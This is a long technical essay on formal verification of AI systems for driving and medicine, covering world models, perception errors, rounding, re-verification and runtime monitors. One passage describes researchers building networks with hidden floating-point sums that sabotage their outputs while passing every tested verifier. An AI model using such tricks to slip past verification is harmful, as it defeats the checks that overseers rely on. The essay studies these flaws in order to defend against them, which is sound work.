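*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this kind of proof to AI in general. They call the environment model a world model. The argument has roughly these steps:

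1. Highly autonomous AI systems, and those in safety-critical uses, need quantitative safety guarantees, which testing alone cannot provide.
2. People can build a world model that describes how such a system affects the outside world, or at least bounds those effects.
3. People can write a specification of which effects are acceptable.
4. A verifier can produce a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.
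5. A system with such a proof is therefore safe to the degree that the guarantee states.

The conclusion follows only if the world model covers reality, and critics have focused on that condition. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, whereas biology has no complete set of rules to reason from. In his example, engineers verified that the software for the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the lander would land successfully. He also objects that even perfect equations need data about the starting state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a complete description of a patient is still very far off.

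Dickson's objections are strong against attempts to simulate the world in full, but many safety proofs need much less. The braking proof requires a lower limit on deceleration but no description of the tyre rubber. A specification that limits insulin doses may need no patient model. The objections are strongest when the specification concerns an outcome, such as survival, that depends on nearly everything about the patient.

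Steve Omohundro, who has written with Max Tegmark in favour of provably safe systems, replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, using the models and design rules each branch of engineering already has, so they do not have to verify arbitrary systems. He also thinks physicists know the laws governing everyday life well enough, and that AI will soon make formal proofs fast and cheap.

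AI's recent progress in mathematics supports his prediction about proofs. His point about design also holds where people control the environment. A manufacturer can build a pump that physically can't exceed a certain rate, and a city can separate cyclists from cars. But hospitals can't redesign their patients, and the laws of physics don't provide a usable equation for sepsis. Most of the uncertainty in the sepsis model comes from how patients differ and how doctors chose their treatments.

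Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing tool, criticises the proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He values formal verification alongside other methods but thinks some papers claim far too much for it. He argues that verification tools cannot usefully handle models with billions of parameters. Small decision trees avoid that objection but not his next one, that reality is partly unknown. Of the world model, he says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time examining specific threats directly.

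A proof that replaces one safety question with another can still be worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. A braking proof replaces a question about every possible drive with a question about the weakest braking a car will ever have, which engineers can investigate on a test track. The sepsis proof replaces a question about one policy with questions about 17,900 combinations of condition and treatment, many of which doctors rarely tried. In that case, a trial of the policy itself would probably be more informative.

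### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems that would have used the programme's verification tools. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA decided to put more into the tools and to broaden them beyond the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first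 demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. ARIA also now thinks timely international agreement on verifying powerful AI before deployment is less likely than it once did, so it focuses on making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Controllers for medical devices and electronic control units for cars appear only in a long list of possible later uses, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

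ARIA's stated reasons are urgency and the faster feedback available in software, not a loss of faith in world models. Still, the environment is easiest to describe in software, because people wrote most of it. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. No learned controller in medicine or driving has had a comparable success, and ARIA's current priorities make it less likely that its programme will produce one.

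### World models written by machines

If AI can write proofs, it might also be able to write the models that the proofs depend on. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026). They gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games with known rules and asked them to write a formal model of each game three times. An automatic audit then checked whether each formal model ran and was internally consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one.

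Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the reference model. The average similarity score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 5 passed every audit but matched the reference only once in 27 attempts, mainly because it added too much. In a bidding game, it added bids that the instructions explicitly ruled out and produced a model with 101 states.

Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because two people can describe the same game at different levels of detail, and the score penalises such differences. The language models also ran with their reasoning turned off, which probably made the results worse, and stronger models now exist. The games were small and discrete, so the results are weak evidence about equations for glucose or traffic.

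If a language model adds an extra way for a pedestrian to move, the proof becomes more cautious, but if it adds an escape lane that does not exist, the verifier may approve a car that relies on it. Omissions can be just as dangerous. For example, an audit of internal consistency would not reveal that a braking model leaves out rain. Omissions were the more common error for four of the five language models when Djaffal and colleagues used open-ended situations instead of games.

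Delgrange proposes a repeating cycle in which a language model writes the world model, a verifier checks it, and new observations correct it. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. He wants the system to track how reliable its model is in each area, so that the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified. This research plan has not yet been tested as a whole. Even a simple version would help with sepsis, because a hospital could refuse to rely on any calculated survival figure that depends on treatments with only a few records.

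## From sensors and records to the model's inputs

The braking tree takes a speed and a gap as inputs, and every proof so far has relied on exact values for both. In a real car, perception software has to estimate the gap from camera images and radar echoes. Similarly, a hospital rule about lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, needs a lactate value, but the patient's record may contain an old value, a wrong one or none. A proof about an interpretable model therefore applies on a road or a ward only under the sixth of the seven assumptions, that the inputs match the true state.

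Benchmarks usually satisfy this assumption by supplying the quantities directly, as the Pong proofs did with the ball's position and speed. The school-bus formula likewise takes the state of the bus's signal as given.

### Range errors and missed obstacles

Suppose the car's sensor can misstate the gap by up to 3 m in either direction. At 20 m/s the car must brake once the gap falls to 53.3 m, but the sensor may then report 56.3 m, and the repaired tree, with its 54 m threshold, would not brake. Raising the threshold to 57 m fixes this. The threshold in the slowest speed band also needs to rise, from 20 to 22 m, while the 110 m threshold in the fastest band is already high enough. The closed-loop thresholds, which allow for half a second between decisions, rise from 24, 64 and 120 m to 27, 67 and 123 m.

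The proof assumes only that the error stays within the 3 m limit, however it varies. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the general problem the same way, checking a controller against the worst possible sequence of estimation errors.

The formula ψ forbids braking when the gap is more than 40 m longer than the stopping distance, so φ and ψ together leave a 40 m window in which the tree may start to brake. An error of up to e metres removes e metres from each end of that window. If e is more than 20 m, no threshold satisfies both formulas.

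If the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, the error has no limit. The software reports an empty road, so a decision tree that braked for every undetected obstacle would also have to brake on every empty road.

Higher thresholds can help if the detector finds the obstacle in some images. At 20 m/s, with two decisions a second, ψ allows four decisions before it is too late to stop. If the detector misses the obstacle in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of four misses in a row is 1 in 10,000. But misses on consecutive images tend to occur together, and in the worst case the chance stays at 1 in 10.

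### Why "every image of a pedestrian" is hard to specify

The perception network is hard to verify because one would have to prove that it reports a pedestrian for every image of a pedestrian. The set of speeds from 0 to 30 m/s is easy to write down, but the set of all images of pedestrians has no comparable description. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for an aircraft on the ground, where one would have to define all the images that look like a runway.

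There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible grayscale images of just 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades, and nearly all of them look like static. If the verifier allowed each pixel a range wide enough to cover pedestrians in light and dark clothes, on the left and on the right, those ranges would also include most of the static. A formula that matched exactly the images with pedestrians would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary.

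Much of the research on verifying image networks therefore proves only robustness, the property that VoTE and TEA checked for tree ensembles. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as robust around a chosen image if its answer stays correct for every image within a distance ε of it, usually measured by how much the pixel values change. Robustness matters because networks can be very fragile. In one of the paper's examples, turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green.

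But a robustness proof covers only small changes to one photograph, not all images of pedestrians. If the camera turns slightly and the scene shifts by one pixel, pixels along sharp edges switch between dark and light, a larger change than a small ε allows. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue that limits on pixel changes fail to capture the structure of many real-world effects, and they model geometric changes to the image instead.

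Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, concentrate on the most dangerous mistakes. They rank the pixels of a stop sign by how strongly each could push the network towards reading "60 km/h", then find the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by ε without causing that mistake. This is a sensible use of limited computing time, but the guarantee covers only one photograph of one sign.

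### Image generators as camera models

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line, has become a standard test for proofs that include a camera. A neural network uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, p, and its heading error, θ. In several studies, the controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. That formula is easy to read and check, so nearly all the difficulty is in the camera and the network.

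Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces an image the camera might capture at a given position and heading. Two more inputs represent other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives one network that turns four numbers into a steering command, so the verifier no longer has to define a set of images. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that it comes close to the centre within 16 seconds if that error is below 10°.

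The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and it depends on heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 × 16 pixels and replaced their original generator with a smaller one. They trained the smaller generator in two ways, and one version produced only the stretches between the painted dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out most views of the dashes.

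Katz and colleagues measured such gaps by calculating how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check is useful, but all the training images came from a flight simulator and covered one 200 m stretch of runway, so the check could not reveal a problem with rain or dusk.

The choice of specification matters too. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that an aircraft stays on the runway if it is within 10 m of the centre line, but that Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m. In *SAVER* (2024), researchers added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m off centre. After 100 m of taxiing, it could not get within 1 m of the line with the required 90% probability.

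In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the approach to emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a network estimates the distance from 32 × 32-pixel images. They divide the starting states into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model and verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
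|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale generator, *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

No controller could have succeeded in most of the failed cells. In this benchmark the car can slow by at most about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s, and just under a third of the starting states leave too little room.

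The colour model has inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so its proofs cover a range of conditions that people can understand. But the researchers trained it on simulated images, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. They also used a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original one. In a separate comparison, about 10 GPU-hours was enough to verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original design, although the original's average distance error was less than half as large. A carmaker could therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

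### Modelling how often perception is wrong

Another approach is to model only the errors, without modeling the images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one heading with another.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
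| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They put these percentages, and similar ones for position, into a probabilistic model of the aircraft and its controller. A verifier then calculated the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. A 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second, because the calculation time does not depend on the size of the perception network.

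The calculation is accurate only if the percentages are. The zero in the table comes from 2,101 images, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.14%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, they left out transitions they had never observed, so a rare and dangerous confusion could be missing. The model also draws errors independently at each step, which may make long runs of the same mistake less likely than they are in reality.

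Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address some of the statistical problems for a braking car whose detector either reports an obstacle or misses it. Suppose the detector finds 95% of obstacles at 40 m but only 70% at 60 m. A single average for the 40 to 60 m band would overstate the detection rate at the far end. Their method estimates how the rate changes within each band and gives the verifier a range of probabilities. They prove that the resulting model is conservative enough with high probability, and they tested it with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator.

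Even a cautious model can fail in a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore report both the minimum chance of a safe run if the model's ranges hold and the probability that they do hold in the new environment, given data collected there. If these were 99% and 60%, an engineer would know that the 99% might not apply. The researchers tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and on a version of mountain car that estimates the car's position from images.

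### Perception contracts

Engineers can also separate the two problems by agreeing on an error limit. A perception contract lists, for each true state, the readings that perception may give. In the braking example, the contract allows any reading from d − 3 to d + 3 when the true gap is d. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of a contract:

- conformance, meaning that the real perception system always gives a reading that the contract allows;
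- correctness, meaning that the controller is safe for every sequence of readings that the contract allows.

A verifier can prove correctness without analyzing any images, as with the 57 m threshold. The people who test the sensor then have a precise question to answer about conformance.

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 km away. Their algorithm estimates an error limit from samples and tries to prove that the landing is safe. If the proof fails, it excludes the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors and tries again. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for the remaining conditions. The algorithm had excluded some scenes with normal background light because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. The aircraft broke the safety rule in 8 of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions.

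The weak point is that the theorem requires every reading to satisfy the contract, but only 92.4% of the 40,000 samples did. In 30 further simulated landings, 98.6% of readings satisfied it, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings were safe, although one left the region calculated in the proof. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. For a drone flying through gates, the researchers had to settle for a contract that covered 72.4% of samples.

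*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts in reverse to work out which true states could have produced a given reading. If the sensor reports a gap of 60 m and the error limit is 3 m, the true gap is between 57 and 63 m, and a cautious controller would use 57 m. This doesn't help if the detector reports that the road is empty, because a contract that allows missed obstacles rules out almost no true states.

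### Specifications written in concepts

A specification could describe pedestrians in words instead of pixels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure how strongly an image shows a concept such as "wheels". These measurements make it possible to write specifications such as "if the network predicts a truck, the image shows wheels more strongly than ears". A specification for driving might require that if the network reports a clear road, the image shows asphalt more strongly than a person.

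One study tested an image classifier with 96.7% accuracy on ten classes, including trucks, cars and planes. It used 18 labelled attributes to derive 522 comparisons that should hold between concepts. The classifier consists of a large encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a small final layer that chooses the class. A simple formula translates the encoder's numbers into CLIP's, so the verifier can work with the numbers instead of the pixels. Each check took at most a few seconds.

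The specifications held only in small regions. The researchers drew boxes around the encoder's outputs for known images, and many specifications failed somewhere in the larger boxes. Some of those failures may involve combinations of numbers that no real image produces. Every specification held in a few of the smallest boxes, but each of those boxes contained a single point.

The specification also depends on CLIP's output for each image. If CLIP fails to detect a person in the dark, a classifier could satisfy the asphalt rule while making the same mistake. The translation between the two models can also introduce errors. In one case CLIP correctly classified a plane, but the translated numbers from the classifier led to "ship".

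### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts named concepts from an image, and a separate model makes the decision using only those predictions. Koh and colleagues named the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* in 2020 and used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify birds from features such as wing colour. A doctor who disagrees with the prediction about a bone spur can correct it and see how the grade changes.

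The decision model can be a small tree, which makes it easy to verify. Suppose a network answers three yes-or-no questions: whether there is a pedestrian, whether they are in the car's path, and whether they are close. A tree that brakes when all three answers are yes has only eight possible inputs, so a verifier can check them all, and the result holds regardless of which network supplies the answers.

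However, the proof covers only how the tree responds to the network's answers. If the network overlooks 1% of pedestrians, the car can fail to brake for that 1% even if the tree is perfect. Extending the proof to real pedestrians still requires showing that the network answers correctly, so the design makes the perception problem clearer but does not solve it.

The concepts may also carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Networks usually output each concept as a score between 0 and 1. If "pedestrian" tends to score 0.62 at night and 0.58 by day, the decision model can use the score to distinguish night from day. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage with a model trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The model did much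 better than chance on digits that were neither, for which the concepts should have been useless.

A proof that covers every possible score still holds when there is leakage. If the tree provably brakes whenever the pedestrian score is above 0.5, it does so whatever else the score encodes. But someone who reads the tree will misunderstand its decisions, and correcting a concept by hand may have unexpected effects. Training the decision model on correct concept labels instead of the network's scores prevents it from learning to use the hidden information. Rounding the scores to yes or no also reduces how much hidden information they can carry. Both precautions may reduce accuracy, but they seem worth trying first for a system that people intend to verify.

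### Missing and mistaken values in medical records

Hospital records already contain named quantities, so a clinical model may not need a perception network. But the recorded values can be wrong, and their errors are as hard to bound as those of a perception network.

Suppose a verifier has proved that a decision tree for sepsis raises an alarm whenever its lactate input is at least 4 mmol/L. If a patient's lactate hasn't been measured and the software fills in a typical value of 1.5, the tree will stay silent even if the true level is 6. It still meets its specification, much as a driving model can when its sensors miss an obstacle. A more cautious system would consider every possible lactate value, but it would then raise the alarm for every untested patient. It would be better to make "not measured" a separate input and specify what should happen in that case, such as asking a nurse to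 take a sample.

Missing values also carry information, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. In 2018 Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied records from two Boston hospitals and found that, for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted survival better than its result. A model trained on such records may partly be learning what the doctors suspected. If the hospital later starts testing everyone on admission, the model's inputs change even though the patients are no different.

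Measurement errors can depend on the patient. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin, and in 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared their readings with blood samples. When the device showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. An error limit based mostly on data from white patients could therefore be too small for Black patients. A model could then follow the hospital alarm rule discussed earlier, which requires a "severe" verdict when oxygen is 75% or lower, for every oximeter reading and still miss some patients whose true level is that low.

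Hospitals also record the same facts differently. Some report glucose in mg/dL and others in mmol/L. Suppose a model provably never recommends insulin when glucose is below 3.9 mmol/L (about 70 mg/dL). If a hospital sends it a reading of 60 mg/dL without converting the units, the model treats it as 60 mmol/L, an extremely high level, and may recommend insulin to a patient whose glucose is already too low. A simple check for implausible values would catch this mistake. Differences in how hospitals assign diagnosis codes are harder to detect because every code looks plausible.

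The outcomes that models learn from have similar problems. Researchers often identify suspected infections in old records by looking for antibiotics and blood cultures, which show what doctors suspected and did. A patient whose infection doctors missed may then appear in the training data as someone without sepsis.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example of a label that reflects treatment comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with some terms for pairs of inputs, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Such a model could help a hospital decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home.

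The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Confounding explains this, as in the vasopressor example. The hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The prediction was accurate, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

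A 1990s project had found the same pattern in rules learned from this data. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. With the additive model, a doctor could find the problem by looking at the asthma term.

A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma error, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. Verification would have exposed it only if someone had specified that changing asthma from "no" to "yes" must never lower the predicted risk. For an additive model with no pair terms involving asthma, checking this takes a single comparison. Proving that the predicted risk rises as blood oxygen falls, or that it never exceeds some limit, would not have revealed the error. People are unlikely to write a rule for every such mistake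 in advance, so reading the model is a good way to find the missing rules.

Readers who find the error can set the asthma term to zero, and the model then satisfies the new rule. Its measured accuracy may fall slightly because the recorded outcomes still reflect the intensive care. The data also can't show what the correct term should be, since they contain few asthma patients who went without that care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model would be riskier, because related inputs, such as other lung diseases, could pick up part of the same effect and make it harder to spot.

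## Keeping a proof valid in the deployed system

The last of the seven assumptions is that everything the proof relies on stays true after release. Even if nobody finds a mistake in a proof about the braking tree, the proof can stop applying to the car because the car's computer calculates slightly differently from the mathematics, someone retrains the tree, or the brakes wear.

### Rounding at a threshold

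Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round most of them. Suppose an engineer lowers the repaired tree's middle threshold from 54 to 53.4 m, which still exceeds the 53.3 m the car needs. The tree should brake at a gap of exactly 53.4 m, because its rule is d ≤ 53.4. But the closest number to 53.4 in the common 32-bit format is about 53.4000015. According to *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), scikit-learn, a popular library for training trees, compares 32-bit inputs with more precise 64-bit thresholds. The rounded gap would therefore exceed the threshold, and the tree would not brake.

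The error is less than two thousandths of a millimetre, and the threshold is almost 7 cm longer than necessary, so φ still holds. A small margin like this is enough for most rounding errors. The closed-loop proof had no margin in its fastest speed band, where the car needs all of the 105 m it has, so any error in the wrong direction would break the proof.

Rounding can affect trees that output numbers much more, because their output jumps at each threshold. ONNX is a format for moving trained models between programs, and *Issues when switching to float*, part of its documentation, demonstrates this effect with a tree designed to fail. After conversion, one prediction changed by 191, and the largest relative change was more than four times the original prediction. Once the number formats matched, the largest difference was 0.00002.

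ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes another cause: the converter replaces division by y with multiplication by 1/y. The two are mathematically equal, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic 49/49 is 1 and 49 × (1/49) is 0.9999999999999999. A tree that tests whether the result is at least 1 would take different branches before and after conversion.

### Sound on paper, wrong about the deployed network

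Sums are less predictable than comparisons because the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

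Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the output the deployed network computes. To exploit this, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate sums like the one above. The result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and under certain conditions it makes the network misclassify almost everything. In one set-up, a sabotaged network was 0.11% accurate when the graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten.

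All ten verifier configurations the researchers tested missed the sabotage that depended on the number format. They also missed the hardest of three versions that depended on the order of addition, although that version did not activate in any of the eight set-ups the researchers ran. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to show that two network verifiers were unsound.

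A network built in good faith is unlikely to contain such a sum, and rounding would normally change its answer only for inputs very close to a decision boundary. The findings therefore matter most to a hospital or carmaker that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. Szász and colleagues show that one standard verification method is sound for the deployed network if the method copies the network's number format, rounding and order of addition. This requires an order that is known and never changes.

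Single decision trees largely avoid the rounding problem because they compare numbers without adding them. If the verifier and the car use the same number formats, they make the same comparisons. Tree ensembles and additive models do add numbers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore made VoTE use the same 32-bit format as the libraries whose models it checks. VoTE also adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, because dividing first can give a differently rounded result.

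The effect is tiny in ordinary ensembles. *TreeWalker* (2026) describes a program for running ensembles that changes the order of the trees. Its results differed from the correctly rounded sums on 7 of 117,096 inputs, by at most 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the issue because the order of addition doesn't affect the total as long as the numbers fit the format. *InTreeger* (2025) converts ensembles to whole numbers, and its predictions matched the originals on every test sample for forests of up to 100 trees.

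Readability also gives some protection against this kind of sabotage. The hidden sums need numbers in the millions or larger that later cancel out, so in an additive model one of the curves would have to be millions of units high, which anyone looking at a plot would notice.

### Proving it again after an update

Suppose retraining lowers the middle threshold from 54 to 52 m. The old proof no longer holds, because at 20 m/s with a gap of 53 m, the car needs 53.3 m to stop and the new tree does not brake. Random tests over the same ranges as before would probably miss this fault, since only about one in 22,000 fails. Engineers would find it immediately by repeating the three original calculations, so they should recheck a small tree completely after every update, whatever regulators require. A few new training examples can change a tree's first test and therefore every branch below it.

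Repeating a proof about a neural network can take hours, so researchers try to reuse the old one. Many verifiers split a problem into cases until they can prove each one. The tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) saves the useful splits and applies them to the updated network. It still proves every case again, so an outdated split can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. Verification was on average 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The savings are modest, and the new network must have the same architecture as the old one.

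The savings can be larger when an update is local. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) considers adding vehicles to a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another. Reusing the existing controllers cut verification time from 236 s to 61 s.

The controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* divide the possible states into boxes and assign one action to each. If a proof fails, the repair procedure changes the action in some of the boxes and resumes the analysis at the earliest step affected. On an adaptive cruise control task, repair and verification took about 2 s and changed 8% of the boxes, while retraining on the failures took 25 s and changed 97%. Both methods started with information about which states make a crash unavoidable. Without that information, the repair took 19 s and changed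 13%.

Engineers can also compare the new model with the old one. If the old model's safety margin exceeds the largest difference between the two models' outputs, its proof also holds for the new model. The same reasoning applies a surrogate's proof to its network. The maximum-deviation method can calculate this difference for trees and additive models.

For neural networks, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) bounds the difference between two versions directly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the advantage of this with two identical copies of a small network. Analysing the copies separately proves only that the difference lies between -1 and 1, while analysing them together proves that it is always zero.

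Another approach is to decide before retraining which changes are safe. Any thresholds of at least 18.4, 53.4 and 105 m satisfy φ, so the retraining software could change them freely above those values and correct any that fell below. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for neural policies by calculating a safe range for every weight and moving each update back into that range. The method was tested only in small grid worlds, such as one where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The guarantee also covers only the original task. If a carmaker retrains its policy for wetter roads, limits calculated for dry roads don't guarantee that the policy is safe in the new conditions.

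### Monitoring the assumptions

The assumptions can also fail even if the software doesn't change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design-time verification always leaves a gap because conditions change and models are incomplete, and it recommends additional checks during operation.

A runtime monitor is software that checks a proof's assumptions while the system is running. Some assumptions of the braking proof are easy to check. For example, the proof covers speeds up to 30 m/s, so the monitor compares the current speed with that limit. It is harder to check that the car can brake at 6 m/s². Measuring deceleration during hard stops should reveal gradual brake wear, but gentle stops give little information about maximum deceleration, and if the first hard stop is on ice, the measurement comes too late.

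Two sensors can check each other. If each is accurate to within 3 m, their readings never differ by more than 6 m, so a difference of 8 m proves that at least one is off by more than 3 m. Agreement doesn't prove that both are accurate, because both may miss the same obstacle.

If a dosing model provably never recommends more than 10 units for any possible input, a change in the mix of patients cannot invalidate the proof. A calculated chance of survival, however, can become wrong when the mix changes. A hospital that tracked 90-day survival, the outcome in the sepsis benchmark, would learn of a change at least three months late. Monitoring the inputs, such as how often doctors order a lactate test, would be quicker, but many changes in the inputs are harmless.

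### What happens after the alarm

Detecting a failed assumption helps only if there is a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A car can usually brake to a stop if the monitor acts while there is still enough room. It can then wait for help, although on a motorway it should not wait in a traffic lane.

A patient with sepsis has no safe state comparable to a stationary car. If a monitor switches off the model, the infection continues, and giving no drug is itself a treatment decision. The natural fallback is to hand the patient back to a clinician, which works well when the decision can wait, such as whether to admit someone to a ward. It works less well for a dose that is due now, because the clinician must be free and must find out what the model has already done. If that takes ten minutes at night, the monitor must raise the alarm at least ten minutes before the patient would come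 to harm. The proof then depends on an assumption about staffing, which the hospital should check by measurement, as it should the proof's other assumptions.

### A small verified layer around an unverified model

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, builds the fallback into the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller that has no guarantee, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple safe controller can take over, often just to stop the system. A monitor switches between the two and, as with the backup that turns off an insulin pump, must do so early enough to keep the system safe.

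Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a rover and an inverted pendulum. They ran the learned controller in its own virtual machine to protect the safe controller from faults and attacks in that machine. They also warn that switching back and forth between the two controllers can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is to switch back to the learned controller only when the system is well inside the safe region.

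Shielding uses the same idea but checks individual actions. Suppose a network drives the car and a shield checks its proposed action every half second. The car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 65 m. If the proposed action is to hold speed, the gap will be 55 m at the next check and the car will need 53.3 m to stop, so the shield allows it. If the proposed action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will reach 21 m/s with a gap of 54.75 m and will need 57.75 m to stop, so the shield blocks it. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), related methods for cars also check road boundaries and whether a fallback is feasible.

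### Guarding a learned driver

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a verified braking layer around a learned driver in simulation. The layer finds obstacles with a simple geometric method that uses lidar, a laser range sensor. It provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this detection limit restricts the speed at which the layer can guarantee a stop. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

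| System | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes finished | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| With the verified layer | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| With the layer using lane information | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

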